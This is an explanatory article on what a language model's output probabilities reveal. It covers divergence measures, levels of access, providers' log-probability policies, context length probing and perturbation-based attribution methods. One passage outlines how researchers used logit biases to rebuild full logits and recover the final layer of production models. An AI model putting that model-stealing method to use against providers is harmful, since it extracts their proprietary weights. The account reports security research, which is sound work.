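# What a language model's output probabilities reveal about it, compared with looking inside

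## Output probabilities and the levels of access to a model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In chatbots and coding assistants, software picks a next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that came into use in 2017. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows.

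Researchers can study what a trained model has learned with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs (text or the probabilities behind it), or with white-box methods, which read or change the computation in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of white-box research, describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, and contrasts this with only observing their outputs.

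Output probabilities don't fit neatly into the contrast between a model's outputs and its internals. They are outputs, but most users never see them, and they hold far more information than the text does, with tens of thousands of numbers for roughly every word of an answer. How much an outsider can learn about a model from these numbers, and where the attempt fails, depends first on what the numbers are and who can access them.

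### From a sentence to an output distribution

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "Fog closed the airport, so she took the", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size as 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Most common English words are single tokens, so the sentence is about nine tokens long, counting the comma.

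The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) gives the dimensions of three models that anyone can download, ranging from a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector to GPT-J with 28 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other positions into each position's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds the results to the incoming vector, so each position carries a running total through the stack. The vectors produced along the way are called activations.

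In a causal transformer, the type of model behind GPT-2 and most chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Fog closed the airport, so she took the", the vector at "airport" can draw on "Fog closed the" but not on "so she took the". Each prediction therefore depends only on the preceding text.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Carlini and colleagues write the whole computation in one line:

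f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the text so far, g(p) is the vector of h numbers that the layers produce at the last position, and W is the matrix of the last layer, with l rows (the size of the vocabulary) and h columns. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "train", "bus" and "plane", with logits of 2.71, 1.39 and 0. The exponentials are about 15, 4 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. A real model does the same for its whole vocabulary, and the resulting list of probabilities is the output distribution.

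The output probabilities determine the logits up to an additive constant. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

Software usually handles probabilities as logarithms. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* defines a log-probability as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. It is 0 if the token was certain and negative otherwise. For example, it is about −0.29 for "train" and −3.00 for "plane". Logarithms make it easy to score longer texts, because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

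### Measuring how far two predictions differ

Many black-box methods change the input and measure how much the output distribution changes. Suppose the same model receives only the last three words, "she took the". Without the earlier mention of the fog and the closed airport, "plane" becomes the most likely next word. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Whole sentence (P) | "she took the" (Q) | Average of the two (M) |
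|---|---|---|---|
| train | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| bus | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| plane | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.275 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much a distribution Q differs from a reference distribution P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over all tokens i. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.824 for "train", −0.045 for "bus" and −0.115 for "plane", and the total is 0.66. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as Q's probability for a token that P favours approaches 0. With Q as the reference instead of P, the result is 0.93, so the order matters. Cífka and Liutkus use the prediction from the longest context as the reference, so that the divergence measures how much information the model loses when the context shrinks.

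They prefer this to tracking the probability of the word that actually comes next, since a text can often continue in several plausible ways. In the table, for example, if the actual next word were "bus", its probability would hardly differ between the columns (0.20 and 0.25), although "plane" is ten times as likely in one as in the other.

The Jensen–Shannon distance does not depend on the order of the two distributions. It is the square root of the mean of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q. In the example, the two divergences are 0.195 and 0.152, their mean is 0.174, and the distance is 0.42. The distance ranges from 0 to about 0.83 with natural logarithms and from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, which give 0.50 for the same example. Some authors leave out the square root and report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here 0.174 with natural logarithms, so figures from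 different papers are comparable only if they use the same conventions.

### Levels of access

What a researcher can do with any of this depends on how much of the computation they can see. At the most restricted level, a user sees only the generated text, which shows the tokens the software picked and nothing about the alternatives. Running the same prompt many times can recover some of the distribution. A thousand runs of the fog sentence would produce "train" about 750 times, give or take 14, but a token with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in those runs. The counts also depend on sampling settings such as the temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before it applies softmax. A provider may fix these settings without revealing them.

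Some services also return the log-probabilities of the top few tokens. A single request then gives exact figures for those tokens, so a user can compare "yes" with "no" as the answer to a question if both are in the list. The user learns only the total probability of the remaining tokens, so can only approximate a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues got around this limit using OpenAI's interface, which let users add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. A large enough bias lifts an unlikely token into the visible list. They rebuilt complete sets of logits this way and used them to recover the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a linear transformation. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

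With the full output distribution, a researcher can compare predictions exactly and find the probability of any text, including text that the model would almost never write. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned logits for the whole vocabulary. In practice, only people who run the model themselves have had access to full distributions.

Access to activations, the vectors a model computes between input and output, lets researchers study the intermediate steps. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as a word's part of speech from these vectors. They can also use activation patching, which copies a vector from one run into another to see whether the answer changes, an intervention that isn't possible with access to output probabilities alone.

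The fullest level of access is to the model's weights and gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would shift if a number inside the model, or in the vectors that represent its input, changed very slightly. Someone with the weights can compute gradients, retrain or edit the model, and record anything that happens when it runs, including everything available at the more restricted levels.

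Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware has every level of access to these models. Researchers who treat them as black boxes do so by choice. Cífka and Liutkus, for example, ran GPT-2 and GPT-J on their own machines but used only the output probabilities. Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-2, LLaMA and the Pythia family of open models because the published weights let them check how accurate its results were.

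### What OpenAI and Google return in late 2026

Providers of closed models decide how much access users get to log-probabilities, and two of the largest have narrowed it. Where OpenAI supports log-probabilities, a reply can include one for each token in the model's answer and a list of top alternatives, in the format described in *Create a model response*. The reply gives these figures only for text that the model writes. To score an existing passage, a user has to send a separate request for each position, and gets the log-probability of the passage's actual next token only if that token is on the list.

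OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, do not return log-probabilities. In its guide to the models, *Using GPT-6.2*, the company tells developers to leave the log-probability parameters out of their requests. OpenAI released both models on 17 November 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, has never supported log-probabilities either.

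Elsewhere in the GPT-6 family, access to log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters unless they set the effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A researcher who obtains log-probabilities from one of these models is therefore studying it with its reasoning switched off, which may not be how most people use it.

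In practice, the number of alternatives returned per token has varied between models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user who tested several older models reported getting five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1 but only one from GPT-5.2, where any request for two or more ended in a server error.

In July 2025 Google published instructions for obtaining log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash through Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the limit as 1 to 20 candidates at each step. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the feature's absence from the newer models was a bug. The answer was that it was intentional and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

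J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A participant in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported losing them on 2.5 as well, so support for the older models may have been intermittent. The answer J_Kvt received does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) made generally available on 13 October.

Researchers usually give three reasons for working without a model's internals. Closed models don't expose them, running a large model oneself and storing its activations takes a lot of compute and storage, and a method that needs only probabilities carries over from one architecture to another. Cífka and Liutkus point out that their method would work on recurrent and convolutional networks, which may have no attention to inspect. The argument from closed models is weaker now that several of the strongest ones return only text, and methods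 that need probabilities seem increasingly limited to open-weight models and a shrinking set of commercial ones.

### Two meanings of "intermediate predictions"

Researchers use the phrase "intermediate predictions" for two things, only one of which is visible from outside the model. The visible kind are the output distributions that a transformer produces at every position of a text. One run over the fog sentence yields nine distributions, the first predicting what follows "Fog", the second what follows "Fog closed", and so on to the end. Each prediction uses the text from the beginning up to its own position.

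Context length probing, which Cífka and Liutkus propose, keeps the end of the text fixed and moves the beginning back one word at a time. The model predicts the word after "the", then after "took the", then after "she took the", until it has the whole sentence again. All of these predictions concern the same missing word. Like the series that starts with "Fog", they are ordinary output distributions and don't require access to the model's activations.

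The phrase can also refer to depth. In the small GPT-2, the vector at the final "the" passes through 12 layers before the model computes any logits. A researcher can take that vector after, for example, the sixth layer and feed it straight into the model's output layer, a technique known as the logit lens. The result is a distribution over the vocabulary that the model never outputs. The technique, which Barez and colleagues describe under the heading "Tracing Predictions Through Depth", requires access to the model's activations.

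On a chart, a model's output probabilities as the context grows can easily be mistaken for predictions decoded from its successive layers, since both appear as a sequence of distributions that settles on an answer. If "train" becomes more likely than "plane" once the words "Fog closed the airport" enter the context, the output probabilities show where in the text the prediction changed, but not which layers produced the change.

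## Shortening the context to see what a prediction depends on

Cífka and Liutkus designed context length probing to explain single predictions. The method compares a model's predictions of the same word as the model is given more and more of the preceding text. Other researchers have since used simpler comparisons like this to estimate how much text a typical prediction needs, to evaluate models that accept very long inputs, and to select training documents.

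### How context length probing works

Suppose the tokens of a document are x(1), x(2) and so on, and the model has to predict x(n+1). Normally it would use everything from x(1) to x(n). With a context of length c it gets only the last c tokens, and its prediction is

p(x(n+1) | x(n−c+1), …, x(n))

The aim is to obtain this distribution for every position n and every context length c up to some maximum. A single run of the model produces a prediction at every position, so each combination doesn't need its own run. If a run starts at token 50, the model predicts token 51 from one token, token 52 from two, and token 53 from three. In a second run that starts at token 51, it predicts token 52 from one token and token 53 from two. Cífka and Liutkus move the starting point through the document one token at a time, and each run covers at most the maximum context length. A document of N tokens therefore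 takes N runs.

They then compute the KL divergence of each distribution from the one with the longest context. The differential importance score of a context token is the fall in this divergence when that token joins the context. (The indices printed in the paper's equation look one off from its own definition of context length, but the description in words is clear.)

For example, take a model with a vocabulary of three words that has to continue "Cows eat fresh". The probabilities are invented.

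| Context | grass | bread | fish | Divergence from longest context | Score of the added token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fresh" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.536 | – |
| "eat fresh" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.201 for "eat" |
| "Cows eat fresh" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.335 for "Cows" |

In the first row, the three terms of the divergence are 0.785 for "grass", −0.139 for "bread" and −0.110 for "fish", which add up to 0.536 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Adding "eat" lowers the divergence by 0.201, and adding "Cows" removes the remaining 0.335. The word "fresh" has no score because the procedure starts with one token already in the context.

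The two scores add up to 0.536, the divergence in the first row. The scores always add up to that divergence, because each one is the difference between two neighbouring rows. A score can be negative if a token moves the prediction away from the final one. Because the reference is the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct, words that mislead the model can also get high scores.

In one of the paper's examples, a barn owl swoops through a dining-room window and a guest runs out screaming. A few lines later, the reader learns that she was "mortally afraid of birds". When the context begins after the owl has left, the top predictions for the last word are "the", "them", "him", "Harry" and "spiders". The divergence drops sharply when the context is long enough to include "owl" and "swoop".

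### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Cífka and Liutkus tested GPT-2 (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6.1 billion). They used eight English documents, totaling 20,672 tokens, from fiction, an online manual and the proceedings of the European Parliament. The maximum context was 1,023 tokens.

Most of the improvement in prediction came from extending the context from about 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's average loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) levelled off somewhere between 16 and 64 tokens. Proper nouns, the exception, were the hardest words to predict from a short context but kept getting easier as the context grew, and from 162 tokens onwards they were easier to predict than common nouns. This makes sense, because a name that appeared a page ago is hard to guess from the current sentence. Proper nouns also had the highest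 average scores as context tokens, although the difference was smaller for the smallest model.

On average, the size of a token's score fell roughly in inverse proportion to its distance from the target. The paper interprets this as a sign that distant tokens seldom carry information that nearer text doesn't already supply. The larger models relied less on long contexts, perhaps because they could extract more information from the nearby text.

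The study used a small sample of text in one language, and its models are now very old. It is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current models.

### The shortest context that is enough

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how little context a prediction needs. It defines the minimal context length as the smallest number of preceding tokens the model needs to rank the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. If the text about cows continues with "grass", the minimal context length is three, because the model ranks "bread" first when given only "fresh", and ranks "grass" first by a margin of only 0.1 when given "eat fresh".

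They used three open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, and six collections of documents: stories, news, Wikipedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. From each collection they took 10,000 positions at which the model predicted the actual next token correctly and confidently from the full context. They filtered this way to keep the models' general weaknesses out of the results. For the long documents they started with the last 32 tokens of context and added 64 at a time.

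The last 96 tokens were enough for 75–80% of the sequences from long documents, which ran to as many as 7,000 tokens. Similar patterns appeared in Wikipedia articles in eight languages, medical and mathematical texts, and Python code. Splitting words into several tokens did not explain the result, since whole words and word fragments had nearly the same distribution of minimal context lengths.

The definition counts only the document's own continuation as correct, even when a different one would also be good, and it ignores every token below the top two. Vakilian and colleagues therefore also propose a distribution-aware minimal context length, which is the shortest context whose output distribution lies within a chosen Jensen–Shannon distance of the full-context distribution. They compare the distributions after applying a decoding strategy, such as nucleus sampling, which keeps only the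 most likely tokens that together reach a set probability (90% in their tests). This version doesn't require the actual next token, so it also works on text a model is still writing.

For LLaMA-3, far fewer sequences pass this test with a short context:

| Documents | Context allowed | Actual next token ranked first with a clear margin | Distribution close to the full-context one |
|---|---|---|---|
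| Government reports | last 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News | last 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | last 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

The results depend heavily on how strict the threshold is. With a permitted distance of 0.2, most sequences still needed only a small part of the context, though the pattern was weaker than before. At 0.1, the distribution of minimal lengths became flatter and in some cases U-shaped, with one group of predictions needing little of the text and another needing almost all of it. Vakilian and colleagues traced the second group mainly to sequences of 200 tokens or fewer, which may be only a paragraph or two. In long documents, the models rarely needed the entire context.

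The claim that "96 tokens are usually enough" seems right for the model's top prediction on words it can predict well. It poorly describes the output distribution as a whole, which often keeps changing as the context grows to include earlier text.

### Comparing one long context with one short one

Many applications don't need the full curve. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, compare just two predictions for each token, one from the full text and one from a short stretch before the token. Their long-short difference is

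log p(token | long context) − log p(token | short context)

In one example, a story opens by introducing a dog named Buddy and much later says that Sarah is happy to play with "Buddy". The model assigns the name a probability of 0.8 given the whole story and 0.1 given only the end, so the difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08.

They call a token a key token if the long context makes it more than 7.4 times as likely (a log-probability difference above 2) and gives it a probability above about 13.5% (a log-probability above −2). The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the long context.

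The researchers tested the criterion on LongEval, where a model has to retrieve a number from one line of a long list, so they knew exactly which tokens depend on distant text. The long-short difference alone separated these answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and using both conditions raised this to 98.2%.

Fang and colleagues did this to improve on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower values are better. It weights all tokens equally, so the few that require distant text have little effect compared with the many that the model can guess from the current sentence. The new measure, LongPPL, averages over the key tokens only. Across nine models, LongPPL on government reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, while the correlation for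 ordinary perplexity was close to zero.

LongPPL uses a separate model to choose the key tokens. When each model chose its own, the measure no longer distinguished good long-context models from bad ones. This is probably because a key token is, by definition, one that the selecting model already predicts fairly well, so a model that misses most distant clues would be scored only on the few it catches. A single model's own long-short differences can therefore show which distant text it used, but not what it overlooked.

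By 2026 the comparison had become a common research tool. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to choose documents for training a model on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They kept documents in which more than 5% of the scored tokens were key tokens, trained Qwen2.5-3B on them, and compared it with a copy trained on randomly chosen long documents. The selected documents raised the average score by 4.5 points on the benchmark HELMET and 3.3 points on RULER. Selecting documents by ordinary perplexity, by how well they compress or by a language model's judgement did no better than random selection. The gains were largest in retrieval, and tasks that require tracking variables or aggregating information across a text showed no consistent improvement. This suggests that long-short differences mostly detect dependence on a specific earlier passage that contains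 the answer.

Vakilian and colleagues also built a version that compares whole distributions and doesn't use the actual next token. It measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between the prediction from the last 32 tokens and the prediction from the full text. With a cutoff of 0.6, it flagged 80–90% of the sequences marked as dependent on distant text by a criterion based on one from Fang and colleagues, and wrongly flagged fewer than 5–10% of the others.

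### How much does distant text contribute?

Estimates of how many tokens depend on distant text differ widely. Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the tokens in government reports had a long-short difference above 2. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling a context that already has thousands of tokens makes more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and makes a smaller share harder to predict. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collect tokens that Llama-3.1-8B predicts better from a local chunk of 4,000 tokens than from the full context. They use these tokens to measure a model's general skill at prediction separately from its use of distant text.

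The two percentages are compatible, because they count different things. A token can become slightly more predictable without becoming 7.4 times as likely.

Averages over large amounts of text show that the small gains add up. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the average loss of four models as a function of context length. On web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or a little over 2,000 tokens, whereas on poetry it seemed to level off. As the context grew, a growing minority of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, and the remaining predictions became slightly more certain. The two effects contributed about equally to the fall in uncertainty.

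Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, estimates how the benefit of context declines with distance. He measured how much better Llama-3.1-8B predicted 30-token passages as he extended the context from 0 to 1,024 tokens, then subtracted the improvement that the same context gave with its tokens shuffled. Across ten collections of speech and writing, the remaining benefit per token was roughly proportional to 1/distance. Since there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 back as between 10 and 100 back, the two ranges contribute about equally. When he measured the benefit in log-probabilities instead of perplexity, the decline was a little steeper, and the fitted exponent implies that each tenfold range would contribute about two thirds as much as the next nearer one.

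A single distant word usually has very little effect on a prediction, which fits the steep decline that Cífka and Liutkus reported. But the distant text as a whole may still affect the prediction substantially.

### Where shortened contexts can mislead

The most important limitation of differential importance scores is that they depend on the order in which tokens enter the context, which always runs backwards from the target. Suppose the text is "Cows graze here. Cows eat fresh" and the target is "grass". The second "Cows" enters before the first and leads the model to predict "grass". The first "Cows" then adds almost nothing, so its score is close to zero, even though it could have had the same effect if the second were missing. Conversely, when two words settle a prediction only in combination, the nearer word changes nothing when it enters alone, and the more distant one gets all the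 credit.

Cífka and Liutkus caution that a high score means a token is informative given the text that follows it, not that it is important in isolation. A low score is also weak evidence that the model ignores the token when given the full text. Repeated clues affect leave-one-out and Shapley scores differently, which are computed by removing tokens from different parts of the context.

Minimal context length is measured only on words that the model predicts correctly and confidently. These words are likely to be easier than average, and many are easy because the last few words are enough to predict them. The filter also discards every case in which the prediction required a distant fact that the model failed to use. The 75–80% figure therefore probably overstates how often nearby text is enough across all the words of a document. The search also stops at the first length that works, though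 a prediction that is right with 96 tokens could in principle be wrong with 500 and right again with more.

Cutting a text can also produce an input unlike anything in a model's training. Cífka and Liutkus argue that this isn't a serious problem for models like GPT-2, since developers usually join the training documents together and split the result into chunks of fixed length. The training data therefore often includes text that begins mid-sentence. They concede that a model trained on data prepared differently might need retraining before the method works. Chat models seem a harder case, because they are trained on complete messages in a fixed format, and half a message may change their behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the missing words.

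Vakilian and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping the full text and using an attention mask, which stops the model from attending to chosen tokens. The remaining tokens keep their original position numbers. Masking isn't strictly black-box access, because it changes the computation inside the model, and commercial interfaces don't offer it. An outside user has to delete the earlier text, which moves the rest to the start of the input. The published results may not hold exactly when text is deleted instead of masked.

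Deleting text both removes information and shortens the input, so either could change a prediction, even if the model handles the shorter input well. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) separates the two effects in three Claude models and GPT-5.5. On two benchmarks, cutting out the middle of the input caused large, significant drops in all four models' performance, mostly because the cut removed the answer. When the researchers deleted only irrelevant material, the drops disappeared, and the smaller Claude models did better on one benchmark with a quarter of the original text than with all of it.

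Barenholtz gave his two models sequences of random tokens, which contain nothing to learn from, and found that perplexity still fell as the context grew, along a curve that looked much like the one for real language. Without the comparison with shuffled text, he could have mistaken this effect for long-range structure. Context length probing has no such control, so it would be sensible to add one before interpreting small scores at great distances, for example by replacing the earlier text with a shuffled copy.

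The long-short comparison also has smaller technical problems. To save time, researchers usually start the short context at the same point for a group of neighbouring tokens. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the "short" context therefore varies from 4,096 to 5,119 tokens. Some documents also have few or no key tokens. One of the 50 documents in that study had none, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their LongPPL values sometimes rose sharply.

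### Cost in model runs

The amount of computation the methods need differs by several orders of magnitude. The table's figures for minimal context length and the long-short difference are calculated from the settings used in the studies.

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Context length probing | N for a document of N tokens |
| Minimal context length | one per length tried, so up to about 110 for a single prediction with 7,000 tokens of context |
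| Long-short difference | one long run and about 28 shorter ones for a document of 32,768 tokens |
| Distance between 32-token and full-context predictions | one extra run on 32 tokens per prediction |

Cífka and Liutkus had to run each model 20,672 times on documents it could have processed once in about 21 chunks. Their experiments took 318 core-days, including debugging and discarded runs, and the logits filled 2 terabytes of disk. Moving the starting point k tokens at a time divides the number of runs by k, but then each score covers a block of k tokens.

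The extra 32-token run takes much less computation. Vakilian and colleagues measured a delay of 35–67 milliseconds, or about 6–8% with a context of 6,000 tokens. But even two-context comparisons take a lot of computation on a large enough collection. Jia and colleagues estimate that scoring their three million candidate documents in full would take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Scoring only the first 64,000 tokens of each document made the process 2.28 times as fast, with almost no loss in selection quality.

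Commercial interfaces that give log-probabilities only for newly generated tokens need a separate request for each combination of position and context length, so these counts don't apply to them. Repeating the 2022 experiment through such an interface would probably take more than ten million requests per model. Testing a single word is still practical. Trying every length up to 1,023 tokens takes 1,023 requests, and doubling the length each time, as Barenholtz did, takes about a dozen.

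## Removing or changing parts of the input

Context length probing removes text only from the beginning of the input. To find out whether an answer depends on one sentence in the middle of a document, a researcher can use attribution by perturbation, which means deleting or replacing that sentence, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. The parts changed can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. The researcher can measure the effect as a fall in the log-probability of the original answer or as a difference between the two whole output distributions, such as the KL divergence.

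The resulting attribution scores show which text led the model to its answer, even when that text doesn't support the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misinterprets a fact. A search for supporting passages might find nothing, but a perturbation method should find the fact the model misread.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each part in turn:

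score(i) = log p(answer | whole input) − log p(answer | input without part i)

Suppose someone asks a model whether a museum is open on Monday. The context includes a notice, "Closed on Mondays", and a table of opening hours with the line "Monday: closed". The model gives the answer "closed" a probability of 0.9 if the context contains at least one of these clues, and 0.3 if it contains neither. Deleting only one clue leaves the probability at 0.9 because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both clues a score of zero, although deleting both would lower the log-probability by log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10.

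Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by considering every order in which the parts could enter the context:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, and v(S) is the log-probability of the answer when the input contains only the parts in the set S. The sum runs over all sets S that leave out part i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

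In the museum example, the notice and the table can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first raises the log-probability by 1.10, and the other adds nothing. Each clue's average contribution is therefore 0.55, half of the total. Context length probing would attribute the whole 1.10 to whichever clue is closer to the end of the input.

Shapley values, however, can't distinguish two clues that duplicate each other from two that only work together. Suppose the notice read "Closed on our weekly rest day" and the table "Weekly rest day: Monday", so that the model needed both clues to reach 0.9 and stayed at 0.3 with one or neither. Leave-one-out would give each clue 1.10, but the Shapley values would again be 0.55 each.

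Shapley values also take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, because the model must be run on every subset of the parts, which is over a million runs for 20 parts. Researchers usually estimate them instead. For long contexts, *TracLLM* (2025) describes adding the texts one at a time in a random order and averaging each text's effect over many random orders.

### A linear model fitted to random deletions

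ContextCite needs far fewer runs. It splits the context into sentences, randomly deletes each one with probability 1/2, and computes the probability p that the model gives to its original answer. After repeating this 32 times or more, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the answer, log(p / (1 − p)), from which sentences were present in each run. A sentence's coefficient is its attribution score.

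The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most coefficients to zero, which works well when an answer depends on only a few sentences. If only k of n sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k · log n, so a much longer document requires only a few more runs. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer.

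Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests to check the scores. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the k highest-scoring sentences. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the scores rank the effects of random deletions. It adds up the scores of the remaining sentences and correlates these sums with the model's actual probabilities. On question answering and news summarization with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights, and similarity in meaning between each sentence and the answer. ContextCite was also good at finding prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document. In 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B, the injected text had the highest score.

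ContextCite adapts LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, which gives more weight to runs that leave the input nearly intact. Kernel SHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A run that keeps m of n parts gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, m) · m · (n − m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m parts from n. With ten parts, a run that keeps one part counts 70 times as much as a run that keeps five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that equal weights identified more influential sentences, especially when there were few runs.

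For the original museum example, an ordinary linear fit to all four combinations of clues gives each clue 0.55, the same as Shapley. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to break down when many sentences contain the same information. If ten sentences all said that the museum was closed on Mondays, random deletion would remove all ten only once in 1,024 runs on average. With 32 runs, ContextCite would most likely give them no weight. Estimating Shapley values from random orders avoids this problem because every order starts with an empty context. ContextCite users can at least detect a bad fit by testing it on a few held-back deletions.

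### When the output is text

Researchers with full access to probabilities can measure how each change to the input affects an answer, even one several sentences long, by computing the original answer's log-probability after the change. Users who receive only text, or log-probabilities only for newly generated text, need another way to turn an answer into a number.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call the functions that do this "scalarizers". Their framework, MExGen, can use the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens if it is available. Otherwise, the model generates a new answer and MExGen measures its similarity to the original, for example by comparing embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text). In their example, the original answer is that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston".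 Deleting "and raised" from the context shortens the answer to "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. Deleting everything about Houston produces "Not in the context", which scores 0.01.

MExGen also works from large units down to small ones. It first scores whole sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the new mix of units. For a text of 50 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word would need about 1,000 runs. Scoring the 50 sentences, splitting the top three into words and scoring the resulting 107 units would need about 160.

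To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen's versions of LIME and Shapley values beat PartitionSHAP, an existing tool, in seven of eight model-dataset combinations. For Llama-3-8B on the SQuAD reading test, the LIME version scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. Plain leave-one-out scored 54.9 within MExGen, so the more elaborate methods added fairly little. MExGen also outperformed the models' own rankings of which text mattered. The margin was 18.9 to 9.5 for Granite-3.3-8B on one set of news articles, but only 14.1 to 13.5 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on another.

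Working without log-probabilities changes the explanations. On summaries by DistilBART, a small model, attribution scores based on log-probabilities had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on text. Of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought that a text-based scalarizer explained the summaries more faithfully, and 35% preferred the log-probabilities. These ratings measure how convincing an explanation looks, not whether it is correct.

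Text outputs also vary by chance, so an answer that changes after a deletion might have changed anyway. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) therefore tests whether the original and altered prompts produce different distributions of answers. The method samples k answers to each prompt. It measures how similar the answers to the original prompt are to one another, and uses this as a baseline for the similarities between the two groups. A permutation test then shuffles the answers between the groups many times and counts how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the observed one.

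*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) warns that a negative result means only that the test detected no shift in meaning with the chosen similarity measure. The two distributions may still differ.

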